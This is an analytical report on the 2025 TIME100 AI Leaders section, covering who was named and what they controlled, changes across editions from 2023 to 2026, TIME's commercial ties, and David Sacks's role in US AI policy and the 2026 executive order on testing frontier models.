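# The Leaders section of the TIME100 AI list in 2025: who was named, what the choice shows, and what the profiles say about risk

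## The list and the people in its Leaders section

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom the editors of the American magazine TIME consider the most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). TIME started it in September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and published the latest edition in August 2026. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor in chief, called the first hundred "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology.

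The 2025 edition of the TIME100 AI list is the third. TIME put it online on Thursday, 28 August 2025, and ran it in the print issue dated 8 September, which reached newsstands on 29 August. The list's four categories are Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The Leaders section comes first and has 23 entries covering 24 people, because two executives at Meta, the owner of Facebook, share an entry. Each entry has a profile, a short article usually credited to one reporter. In print, most of the profiles are a single paragraph.

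The Leaders section includes no serving government officials. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (informally the "AI czar"), is listed as a Shaper, as are several other officials.

### How TIME chose the names

TIME (2025) says in its press release that editors and reporters spent months researching the 2025 list and asked industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources" for recommendations. Climate Change AI (2025), a nonprofit whose co-founder Priya Donti is on the list, adds that the staff also reviewed the past year's key AI stories. The process for the first edition was similar. According to Jacobs, the staff cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Starting from recommendations and the year's news probably favours people whom other executives know and reporters already cover.

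The list also has high turnover. In the editor's letter that opens the print issue, TIME (2025) counts only 16 honorees across all four categories who had appeared on the list before. Power over AI did not change hands that much in a year, so much of the turnover must come from the editors' preference for new names.

The letter comes closest to giving a criterion for influence when it discusses money. It says that investment in computing equipment was growing at nearly four times the rate of GDP, and that many of the year's honorees were deciding how to spend it. Three of the five people it names as examples, Masayoshi Son, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are in the Leaders section. But this is a remark in an introduction, and TIME did not present it as a test for inclusion or publish a scoring rule or a definition of "Leader".

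Job titles don't reveal the definition either. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) lists the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree as a Leader but the head of Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, as an Innovator. The chief executives of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips, and the robotaxi company Pony.ai are also in different categories. OpenAI's head of products is a Leader, while Anthropic's chief product officer is an Innovator. Each placement may be defensible, but TIME states no rule that explains them, so an executive's category should be given little weight.

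The order of the entries is not a ranking either. Both online and in print, the section opens with Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, an internet security company, ahead of the heads of OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. TIME chose four honorees for in-depth profiles, and Prince is the only Leader among them.

A place in the section is good evidence that TIME's staff thought a person mattered in 2025, but a missing name is weak evidence of anything. The section names nobody from Google or Microsoft, for example, yet TIME can hardly have thought Google unimportant, since its profile of Prince centers on his claim that Google's AI summaries have made it far harder for news sites to attract readers.

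### The entries and what each post controlled

The table gives each post as TIME printed it in the magazine. Some posts are worded differently on the website, which lists Musk as the founder of xAI rather than its CEO, and Strive Masiyiwa as executive chairman of his company as well as its founder. The grouping by what each person controls is not TIME's.

| What the person controls | Name | Post in August 2025 | Organisation |
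|---|---|---|---|
| Labs and model makers | Sam Altman | CEO | OpenAI |
| | Fidji Simo | CEO of applications | OpenAI |
| | Dario Amodei | CEO | Anthropic |
| | Elon Musk | CEO | xAI |
| | Mark Zuckerberg | CEO | Meta |
| | Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman | Co-leads | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| | Liang Wenfeng | CEO | DeepSeek |
| | David Holz | Founder and CEO | Midjourney |
| Chips | Jensen Huang | CEO | Nvidia |
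| | C.C. Wei | Chairman and CEO | TSMC |
| | Rene Haas | CEO | Arm |
| | Cristiano Amon | CEO | Qualcomm |
| | Ren Zhengfei | Founder and CEO | Huawei |
| Capital, cloud and networks | Masayoshi Son | Founder and CEO | SoftBank |
| | Andy Jassy | CEO | Amazon |
| | Strive Masiyiwa | Founder | Cassava Technologies |
| | Matthew Prince | CEO | Cloudflare |
| Robots and cars | Wang Xingxing | CEO | Unitree Robotics |
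| | Amnon Shashua | Founder and CEO | Mobileye |
| Data, business software and advice | Steve Huffman | CEO | Reddit |
| | Adam Evans | Executive vice president and general manager | Salesforce AI |
| | Ravi Kumar S | CEO | Cognizant |
| | Allie K. Miller | CEO | Open Machine |

The largest group is the labs and model makers. It centres on frontier labs, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are clearly frontier labs. The group also includes Midjourney, which is not one because its models only generate images and video. The head of a frontier lab decides what to train, when to release it and on what terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman had just used that power in early August, when the company launched its model GPT-5. He was also trying to convert OpenAI into a for-profit company, which TIME said would give it access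 to tens of billions of dollars in new capital.

Simo decided what OpenAI built from its research. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, reported in May that she would leave Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, to run a new Applications division. Fortune's later profile, *Fidji Simo*, says that by creating the post, Altman in effect split OpenAI into one half that did the research and ran the computing power and another that handled all of the company's dealings with the outside world. Simo led the second half, which had to earn money at a company that estimated its loss for the previous year at $5 billion.

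Amodei decided how fast Anthropic trained and sold its Claude models. He also set its position on regulation, and was one of the few AI chief executives to argue against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Musk controlled both a model and a channel for distributing it, since xAI had built its chatbot Grok into X, his social media platform. At Meta, Zuckerberg controlled a budget of tens of billions of dollars for computing power and researchers, some of whom reportedly received nine-figure offers. Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, and Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, could direct the work of the laboratory this money was building. The laboratory's stated aim was "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI system smarter than humans.

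Liang made his most consequential decision in January 2025, when his Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company cannot recall such a model once it is released and has little control over how people use it. TIME describes R1 as the first open-weight model to challenge OpenAI's newest release at the time. Investors responded by selling American technology stocks, partly because of R1's $6 million training cost. That figure excluded a cluster of chips that the research firm SemiAnalysis priced at roughly $1.6 billion.

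Holz could choose what material Midjourney's generators learned from. Disney and Universal sued the company over alleged copyright infringement in June, and Midjourney's lawyers answered that such training is "fair use".

The chip executives work at different points in the supply chain. Haas set the terms on which others could use Arm's designs; Malaysia's government had announced that it would pay $250 million over ten years for blueprints to develop its own AI chips. Huang decided what Nvidia, a company worth $4 trillion, built and, within limits, who could buy it. He needed the US government's agreement to sell certain AI chips to China, one of the world's largest markets, and in August the Trump administration gave it in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

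TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and Wei's post let him decide where the factories went. In March TSMC announced a further $100 billion for manufacturing in the United States, on top of $65 billion for Phoenix. Amon could shift AI work from data centres to devices through the processors that Qualcomm sells for phones and vehicles. Ren decided how far Huawei would go in building a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip reportedly reached up to 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

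Son chose where SoftBank, his Japanese investment group, invested. He had put large sums into OpenAI and Arm and had pledged to raise $100 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project. Jassy decided which models Amazon's cloud service offered and how hard Amazon would compete with Nvidia. Amazon was building a supercomputer for Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of its own Trainium chips. GeekWire's *Time's 100 most influential people in AI includes tech leaders* (2025) noted that TIME also credited Jassy with the AI-powered robots in Amazon's warehouses. Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean billionaire, could decide which African countries got advanced computing power first. Cassava's first data centre was about to open in South Africa, and others were planned in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco.

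Prince is perhaps the clearest example of how much one person's position can decide. About 20% of the internet runs through the network of his company, Cloudflare. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block, by default, the "crawler" programs that collect web pages as training data for AI companies. It presented the change as a defence of publishers, whose work the crawlers took without sending them readers. The change affected every AI developer that relied on open access to those sites.

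Wang Xingxing could decide what Unitree charged for its robot dogs and humanoids and how widely to sell them. The company sold half of them outside China. Shashua decided what driver-assistance technology Mobileye offered carmakers, which had already put the company's chips in more than 200 million vehicles.

Huffman decided which AI companies could train on Reddit's archive of conversations and what they paid. Google and OpenAI had deals. In June, Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no deal, for allegedly using the data anyway. Anthropic disputes the accusation. Evans decided what Salesforce's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would do for its business customers. Kumar decided how Cognizant, an IT services company, packaged such agents for its clients and what AI training it offered workers. Miller, by contrast, could decide only what to recommend to the companies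 her firm advises, which she says include the drug maker Novartis.

The section includes both an adviser and the man who runs Nvidia, so the word "Leader" covers very unequal amounts of control. Jacobs's image of a map suits this part of the list rather well, but the links between its members matter as much as who they are, because the 24 people are not independent centres of power. Son's money backed both Altman's company and Haas's. Amodei's models depended on Jassy's data centres, and Masiyiwa's data centres depended on a partnership with Nvidia. Altman was an investor in Reddit, which sold its data to OpenAI.

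### Later changes of post

Simo's post changed most clearly. By 2026 her title was CEO of AGI deployment (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI more capable than humans at almost everything), and she went on medical leave that spring. On 9 July she announced that she was stepping down while she dealt with a chronic illness (Ray, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*, 2026). She would stay on as a part-time adviser (eNCA, *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health*, 2026). OpenAI planned to divide her duties among other executives rather than name one successor (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles*, 2026). This left no single head for the half of the company that Altman had assigned to her in May 2025.

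Musk's label, at least, changed the following year. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published on 27 August, lists him as CEO of SpaceX, his rocket company, where the 2025 edition had xAI. Altman was still CEO of OpenAI but shared his entry with its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Amodei shared his with Daniela Amodei. TIME called them co-founders of Anthropic, a description that fits them both and doesn't necessarily mean that his own job had changed.

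Prince was still Cloudflare's chief executive in October, according to Fortune (2026). Wang was still running AI work at Meta in September, when *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the prominent researcher's departure. Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) placed Tulloch in "Alexandr Wang's AI division" and did not mention a co-lead.

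## What changed in the Leaders section from 2023 to 2026

Only Sam Altman has been in the Leaders section in all four editions. Over that time, the section gained executives of Chinese companies, lost its investors, and for one year had nobody from Google. Some of these changes probably reflect real shifts in power over AI, but others disappear when the count includes a second category of the list.

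### Counting the four editions

The table covers the people TIME placed under "Leaders" on its own pages, with the posts they held at the time. It counts people rather than entries because some entries name two or three. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 24 entries but 25 people, since Dario and Daniela Amodei share one. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) has 15 entries with one person each, a total Wu (2024) also reports.

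A company counts as Chinese if it is based in mainland China, so Taiwan's TSMC does not. A chip executive is someone whose company sells chips, chip designs or chip manufacturing to others. This excludes Amazon, which designs AI chips mainly for its own data centres. An investor is someone whose main job is investing for profit. Kai-Fu Lee appears in two rows because he ran a Chinese venture capital firm.

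| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries / people | 24 / 25 | 15 / 15 | 23 / 24 | 23 / 26 |
| Executives of Chinese companies | 2: Kai-Fu Lee (Sinovation Ventures), Robin Li (Baidu) | 2: Liang Rubo (ByteDance), Wang Xiaochuan (Baichuan) | 3: Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek), Ren Zhengfei (Huawei), Wang Xingxing (Unitree) | 4: He Tingbo (Huawei), Liang Mong Song (SMIC), Liang Rubo (ByteDance), Eddie Wu (Alibaba) |
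| Chip executives | 2: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sandra Rivera (Intel) | 2: Huang, C.C. Wei (TSMC) | 5: Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm), Rene Haas (Arm), Huang, Ren, Wei | 3: He, Liang Mong Song, Hock Tan (Broadcom) |
| Investors | 4: Marc Andreessen, Daniel Gross, Reid Hoffman, Lee | 1: Masayoshi Son | 1: Son | 0 |
| Google or Microsoft executives | 4: Demis Hassabis, Lila Ibrahim (Google); Kevin Scott, Jaime Teevan (Microsoft) | 3: Hassabis, Sundar Pichai (Google); Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 0 | 2: Ibrahim, Elizabeth Reid (Google) |
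| Also in the previous edition's section | – | 3: Altman, Hassabis, Huang | 5: Altman, Huang, Son, Wei, Mark Zuckerberg | 3: Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk |
| Also in the 2023 section | – | 3: Altman, Hassabis, Huang | 5: Altman, Dario Amodei, Huang, Musk, Alexandr Wang | 6: Altman, Daniela and Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Ibrahim, Musk |

A few Leaders could be classified differently. Mobileye sells chips as part of its driver-assistance systems, and counting its chief executive in the chip group would raise that group's 2025 total to six. Zhuang Rongwen, a Leader in 2024, ran China's internet regulator, so he was an official rather than an executive.

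The number of Chinese executives in the Leaders section doubled from two in 2023 to four in 2026. Their share of the section rose from 8% to 15%, but not steadily. It was 13% in 2024, when the section was small and included two Chinese executives, and 12.5% in 2025, when it included three. Numbers this small are weak evidence of a trend. If the six Chinese executives from 2023 and 2026 were assigned at random to the 51 places in those two sections, 2026 would get four or more of them about 35% of the time.

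The Innovators category is stronger evidence that the rise is real. It had nobody from a Chinese company in 2023 or 2024 and one person in 2025, James Peng of Pony.ai. In 2026 it had five: the heads of Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Manus and the robot maker AgiBot, and an executive vice president of the carmaker BYD. Across both categories, the count rose from two in 2023 and 2024 to four in 2025 and nine in 2026, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

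By contrast, the number of chip executives stayed at five in each edition from 2024 to 2026 when the Innovators are included. The Leaders section had two in 2024, five in 2025 and three in 2026. TIME also listed the heads of AMD, Groq and Cerebras as Innovators in 2024, and the heads of Micron and Cerebras in 2026.

The 2026 Leaders section includes the heads of two data-centre companies, CoreWeave and Nscale. This partly supports The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, which described the section as full of "people who own physical objects". However, two of the nine people it named, from Micron and Cerebras, are listed as Innovators, not Leaders.

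Investors also stayed on the list after leaving the Leaders section. TIME named Vinod Khosla a Shaper in 2024, Peter Thiel in 2025, and Pat Grady and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital in 2026.

The last two rows suggest that TIME rotates its names. The 2026 section shares six people with 2023 but only three with 2025, even though who holds power should have changed less since 2025 than since 2023. Brockman and Daniela Amodei each returned in an entry shared with a colleague, but the overlap with 2023 is still larger without them.

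People also moved in and out of the Leaders section without changing jobs. Musk was a Leader in 2023 and again in 2025, but *No 'Time' for Musk* (Herzlich, 2024) reported that he was missing from the whole 2024 list. He ran xAI throughout. Dario Amodei was a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader in the other three editions, with the same job each year.

TIME has more or less confirmed that it prefers new names. The 2023 list was the first, so it had no earlier names to avoid, and the editor in charge told TIME that the list aimed to highlight "the industry leaders at the forefront of the AI boom", among others. The editor's letter in TIME (2024) said that the staff had looked for "the best new additions" to the group, and that 91 of the names had not been on the first list.

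TIME's preference for new names seems to be weaker for Leaders than for the other three categories. TIME counted 16 returning honorees in 2025, and at least ten of them were among the 24 Leaders: eight former Leaders, plus Nat Friedman and Steve Huffman, who had been Shapers in 2024. At most six were in the other categories. TIME apparently found the best-known chief executives harder to replace than artists or researchers.

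### The three Chinese Leaders of 2025

The profiles of Liang Wenfeng, Ren Zhengfei and Wang Xingxing are each based on a specific achievement. The Chinese news site Dute News reprinted much of their text in *《时代》周刊年度AI百人榜出炉,任正非、梁文锋、王兴兴等入选* (2025).

Liang's achievement was R1, a model that reportedly cost $6 million to train. According to TIME, the news briefly wiped $1 trillion off the stock market. Meta and OpenAI used the panic to press the White House to block state AI laws and approve training on copyrighted material.

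The cost figure comes from DeepSeek, as Fortune (2025) noted that January, and it seems to be for an earlier model. Peter Fisk's *Liang Wenfeng* traces it to a December 2024 paper, published a month before R1's release, in which DeepSeek's researchers estimated that they had trained a model on 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for under $6 million. That model was DeepSeek-V3, and Martin Cid also gives the figure for V3. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3.

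The estimate covers chip time for the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's far larger figure for DeepSeek's hardware. It is also a poor comparison for Stargate's budget, which is meant to cover several years of construction.

In *Liang Wenfeng*, an earlier TIME profile, Campbell (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot was comparable to ChatGPT but used a fraction of the advanced Nvidia chips. Campbell also reported that Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, which reflects how worried investors were rather than how well the model performed.

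By late 2026 Chinese models were still slightly behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison covers the stronger models that American labs have not released. According to The State of AI, the editor's letter for the 2026 list said that Moonshot's models sometimes beat the strongest American ones.

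The gap in chips is much wider. Ren's profile reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60% of an H100's performance, but that is a best case and excludes training. By then, Nvidia also had better chips than the H100, which first shipped in 2022. The figure also doesn't account for how many chips a company can make.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, the total computing power of Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

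TIME also wrote that Huawei had built its CloudMatrix 384 system from "domestic chipsets", which is misleading. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the system's 910C chip that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei designed the chip, but in 2025 it depended on foreign suppliers for the parts hardest to make. CloudMatrix is perhaps more impressive than the chip. It links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on this kind of scale.

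Ren's own assessment was more modest than his profile. According to a later Fortune article (2025), he told Chinese state media in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones, though he thought better packaging could narrow the gap. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design*, reported that Ren saw packaging and open-source design as ways around American restrictions.

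*Wang Xingxing* (Booth, 2025) opens with dozens of Unitree robots dancing in step on Chinese television. It also reports Unitree's claims that it has two-thirds of the market for robot dogs and makes the world's best-selling humanoid. Even if true, these claims show only how well the robots sell. TIME noted that Unitree's robots were popular with roboticists abroad because they are cheap and durable, but that is a long way from doing useful work in homes and factories. Wang described such work as a hope, and thought AI would have to improve before a robot could, for example, clean a room it had never seen.

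A year later, Unitree's CEO was still cautious, even though investors had sent the company's shares up 460% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*).

None of the three men is in the 2026 Leaders section, but their absence does not necessarily mean they had lost influence. Huawei kept a place through He Tingbo, who led its chip unit, HiSilicon, while it developed the Ascend line, according to Compare the Cloud's *He Tingbo of Huawei's HiSilicon named to TIME100 AI 2026* (2026). TIME put Wang on its cover in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026), but left him out of both the Leaders and the Innovators a month later.

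ByteDance's Liang Rubo was a Leader in 2024, was missing from the section in 2025 and returned in 2026, when TIME's *Liang Rubo* (2026) credited his company with an AI assistant that had 345 million monthly users. The assistant probably already had many users when he was left out in 2025.

### Google's missing year and the "Architects of AI"

The number of Leaders from a company does not reliably measure its power. Google and Microsoft went from three Leaders in 2024 to none in 2025, but Fortune included Google's chief executive on its list of powerful people in both years (Fortune's *Sundar Pichai*). TIME itself named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year in December 2025, fifteen weeks after it published the Leaders section.

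One of the two covers shows eight people sitting on a steel beam (Catalini, 2025, *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*). Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Altman and Dario Amodei were all 2025 Leaders. The other three were not: Lisa Su of AMD, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom TIME had listed as a Shaper, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had been a Leader in 2023 and 2024, and he held the same post in August. TIME most likely left him out in 2025 because it wanted to name somebody else.

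The cover also gives a different impression of Chinese influence in AI than that year's Leaders section does. Three of the 24 Leaders worked for Chinese companies, but nobody on the cover did. The two selections had different purposes, since the cover honoured the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI" and had room for only eight.

Because TIME rotates the names, sometimes leaving out a familiar executive to make room for a new one, the count for a company or country can fall even when its position hasn't changed. The rise in Chinese executives is better supported than most of the changes in the table because it appears in two categories and the models of late 2026 are an independent reason to expect it.

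### Commercial and funding ties

TIME has financial links to some of the companies whose executives it lists. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, bought the magazine in 2018. Two heads of Salesforce's AI business have been Leaders, Clara Shih in 2023 and Adam Evans in 2025, and the company's chief AI scientist was an Innovator in 2024. Oracle and IBM, which also sell software to large businesses, had no Leader until 2026. This looks a little generous to Salesforce, but the company is a major seller of AI agents, and editors with no connection to it might have made the same choices. Benioff has repeatedly said he stays out of TIME's editorial decisions, according to Catalini.

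The magazine also works with AI companies. In the editor's letter, TIME (2025) said that partnerships with companies such as OpenAI had helped make it one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT, and that it had launched audio briefings with Scale AI that summer. The 2025 Leaders included two people from OpenAI, as well as Alexandr Wang, who had co-founded Scale AI before he moved to Meta. But Wang and OpenAI's Altman had also been Leaders in 2023, two years before the audio briefings began.

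Sponsorship is a third link. The press release for the 2025 list in TIME (2025) named four partners for a related dinner in San Francisco: PepsiCo, the investment firm General Catalyst, Cognizant and Qualcomm. The chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm were both Leaders that year. Cognizant was a sponsor again in 2026, along with Deloitte and Booking.com, but no sponsor had an executive in the Leaders section. That is slight evidence against the idea that sponsors buy a place, although rotation alone could explain why Cognizant's chief executive did not return.

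In 2024 TIME disclosed that two of its writers, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had joined it through the Tarbell fellowship for early-career journalists, and that most of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. TIME said it remained editorially independent of both organisations. Booth and Pillay wrote 11 of the 23 Leader profiles in 2025. The credits for that edition list them without the disclosure, possibly because their fellowships had ended.

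The closest overlap came in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna, was a Leader. Her profile was the only one in the section with the byline "TIME Staff" instead of a reporter's name. TIME gave no reason, but it may have wanted to keep the two fellows from covering their funder. In 2025, this funding tie could more plausibly have affected what the profiles say than who was chosen.

These overlaps are not evidence that any tie affected the choice. They would look much the same if the editors had ignored them, because the big AI companies are both natural subjects for such a list and natural partners for a magazine that covers AI. The State of AI examined the 2026 sponsors and found no sign that they influenced the names. It did note that TIME has built a business on events that bring the industry together, and that the list supplies guests for them. That may give the magazine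 a commercial reason to keep finding new names, whoever the sponsors are.

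## Officials of the second Trump administration and the list

TIME's 2025 editor's letter singled out five people for their power over AI spending. Two came from government: David Sacks, the White House AI czar, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. TIME placed Sacks among the Shapers, although the letter describes his power in the same terms as Altman's.

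### Who else was named

The letter mentions only one member of the Trump administration, Sacks. It also names the French minister Clara Chappaz, but as one of the people warning about AI. Euronews (2025) highlighted Virkkunen and Chappaz among the Europeans on the list.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, also did much of the administration's work on AI. Neither is among the Leaders or the Innovators of 2025. Krishnan did appear that December in a separate TIME feature, Person of the Year, according to The Global Indian.

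Elon Musk, one of the Leaders, had also recently worked for the administration. Nover noted in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* that Musk was already leading the effort to make government more efficient when Trump chose Sacks in December 2024. That effort became the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff went into federal agencies to cut jobs and spending. Musk doesn't count as an official here because he left months before TIME published the list, and TIME honoured him as the founder of xAI. Still, few other Leaders had been so close to the president.

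The categories also split up a group of people who have known each other for decades. Fortune's *Peter Thiel* (2025) lists Sacks, Musk, Kratsios and Vice President JD Vance among more than a dozen associates from Thiel's ventures who brought his outlook into the federal government. Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, was a Shaper in 2025, like Sacks.

### Sacks's post and policies

Sacks is a venture capitalist, a former PayPal executive and a co-host of the podcast *All-In*. Trump said that Sacks would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). He served as a special government employee, a status that limits a person to 130 days of government work a year and requires no Senate confirmation. It also let him remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the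 investment firm he co-founded in 2017.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Sacks and Krishnan helped write. The plan called for removing "onerous regulation", speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories, and using AI more widely in government, especially in the Defense Department. The *All-In* podcast helped host the launch in Washington. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) called the event a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy".

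TIME's *David Sacks* (2026) calls Sacks instrumental in the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Trump directed the federal government to challenge these laws because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). States have kept legislating, and both New York and California have passed laws on frontier models.

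His main argument for light regulation is that China would otherwise take the lead. In January 2026 he warned that America could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). By June he was putting the American lead at six to nine months and saying that overregulation could end it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July he pointed to the strong results of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

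Sacks's estimate of the lead is plausible. It is longer than the three months Raschka calculated for the best public models in December, and close to Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity. With a lead that short, delay matters, but how much depends on the rule. A government review that held up every release by 30 days would take up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, but only once, because the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A law against discrimination by algorithms might not slow the training of a frontier model at all.

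America's lead in chips is much larger, and Sacks wanted looser rules on selling them abroad. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence in government, describes him as a key voice for lifting export restrictions on AI chips and says he negotiated a deal with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. Supporters argue that such sales keep other countries dependent on American technology, but sales to China could also narrow the lead that Sacks says he wants to protect.

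### The critics and the replies

Critics object to Sacks's investments. He wrote policy for an industry in which his firm invests, and his special status came with lighter rules on public disclosure. Before he took office, he and Craft Ventures sold their direct holdings of cryptocurrency, but he kept stakes in crypto start-ups. The Revolving Door Project also objects to the make-up of PCAST, where by its count 12 of the 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

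Sacks denies having a conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman called that narrative false when the New York Times examined his holdings in November 2025. His investments give him a reason to favour the industry, but he might have acted the same way without them. According to TIME, he has long held that the industry should be left to run free.

AI safety advocates object to the policy itself because it leaves companies to judge their own products. Sacks has more or less accepted that description. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

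He had given his reasons in a post on X in August 2025, the month of the list. Lichtenberg (2025) discussed the post in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. He argued that the "doomers" had expected one company's model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, but that the leading models instead had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another. This is a fair point against the fear that a single lab will dominate. It is much weaker evidence that any of those models is safe, and close competition gives every lab a reason to hurry.

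By September 2026, Sacks was questioning his opponents' motives. He suggested that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Trump went further, calling the idea that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax and saying he would not allow a slowdown (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, 2026).

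### The order on testing AI models

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026, when he reached the time limit on his status. Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, later succeeded him. Sacks stayed on as co-chair of PCAST, which can only advise, alongside Kratsios. Trump had promised in 2024 that Sacks would lead the council, but it had no members besides the co-chairs until the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first ones on 25 March.

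Two months later, Sacks showed how much influence an adviser can have. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May setting up a voluntary process for the government to test frontier models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. An official quoted by Lawfare said Sacks had phoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and "derailed it". Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, an argument Sacks also makes.

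Accounts differ on how much the call mattered. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes sources as saying the signing fell through mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Kahn's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) gives Mark Zuckerberg a key role in the lobbying as well, and adds that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI. The accounts of the phone call come from anonymous officials, some of whom may have resented losing their order. Still, the reports agree that Sacks opposed the signing and spoke to Trump before it fell through.

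Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported that Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. TIME's profile of Sacks dates the postponement to March, but this must be a mistake because the profile also says the signing came less than two weeks later.

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order gives it up to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

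The rest of the process stayed voluntary. Agencies were to design secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then ask whether their model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

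Sacks delayed the order but did not stop it. The government got a testing process that he had resisted, but with a third as much time and no power to compel anyone. The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it.

### Arvind Raman and the placing of officials

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does some of the testing. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

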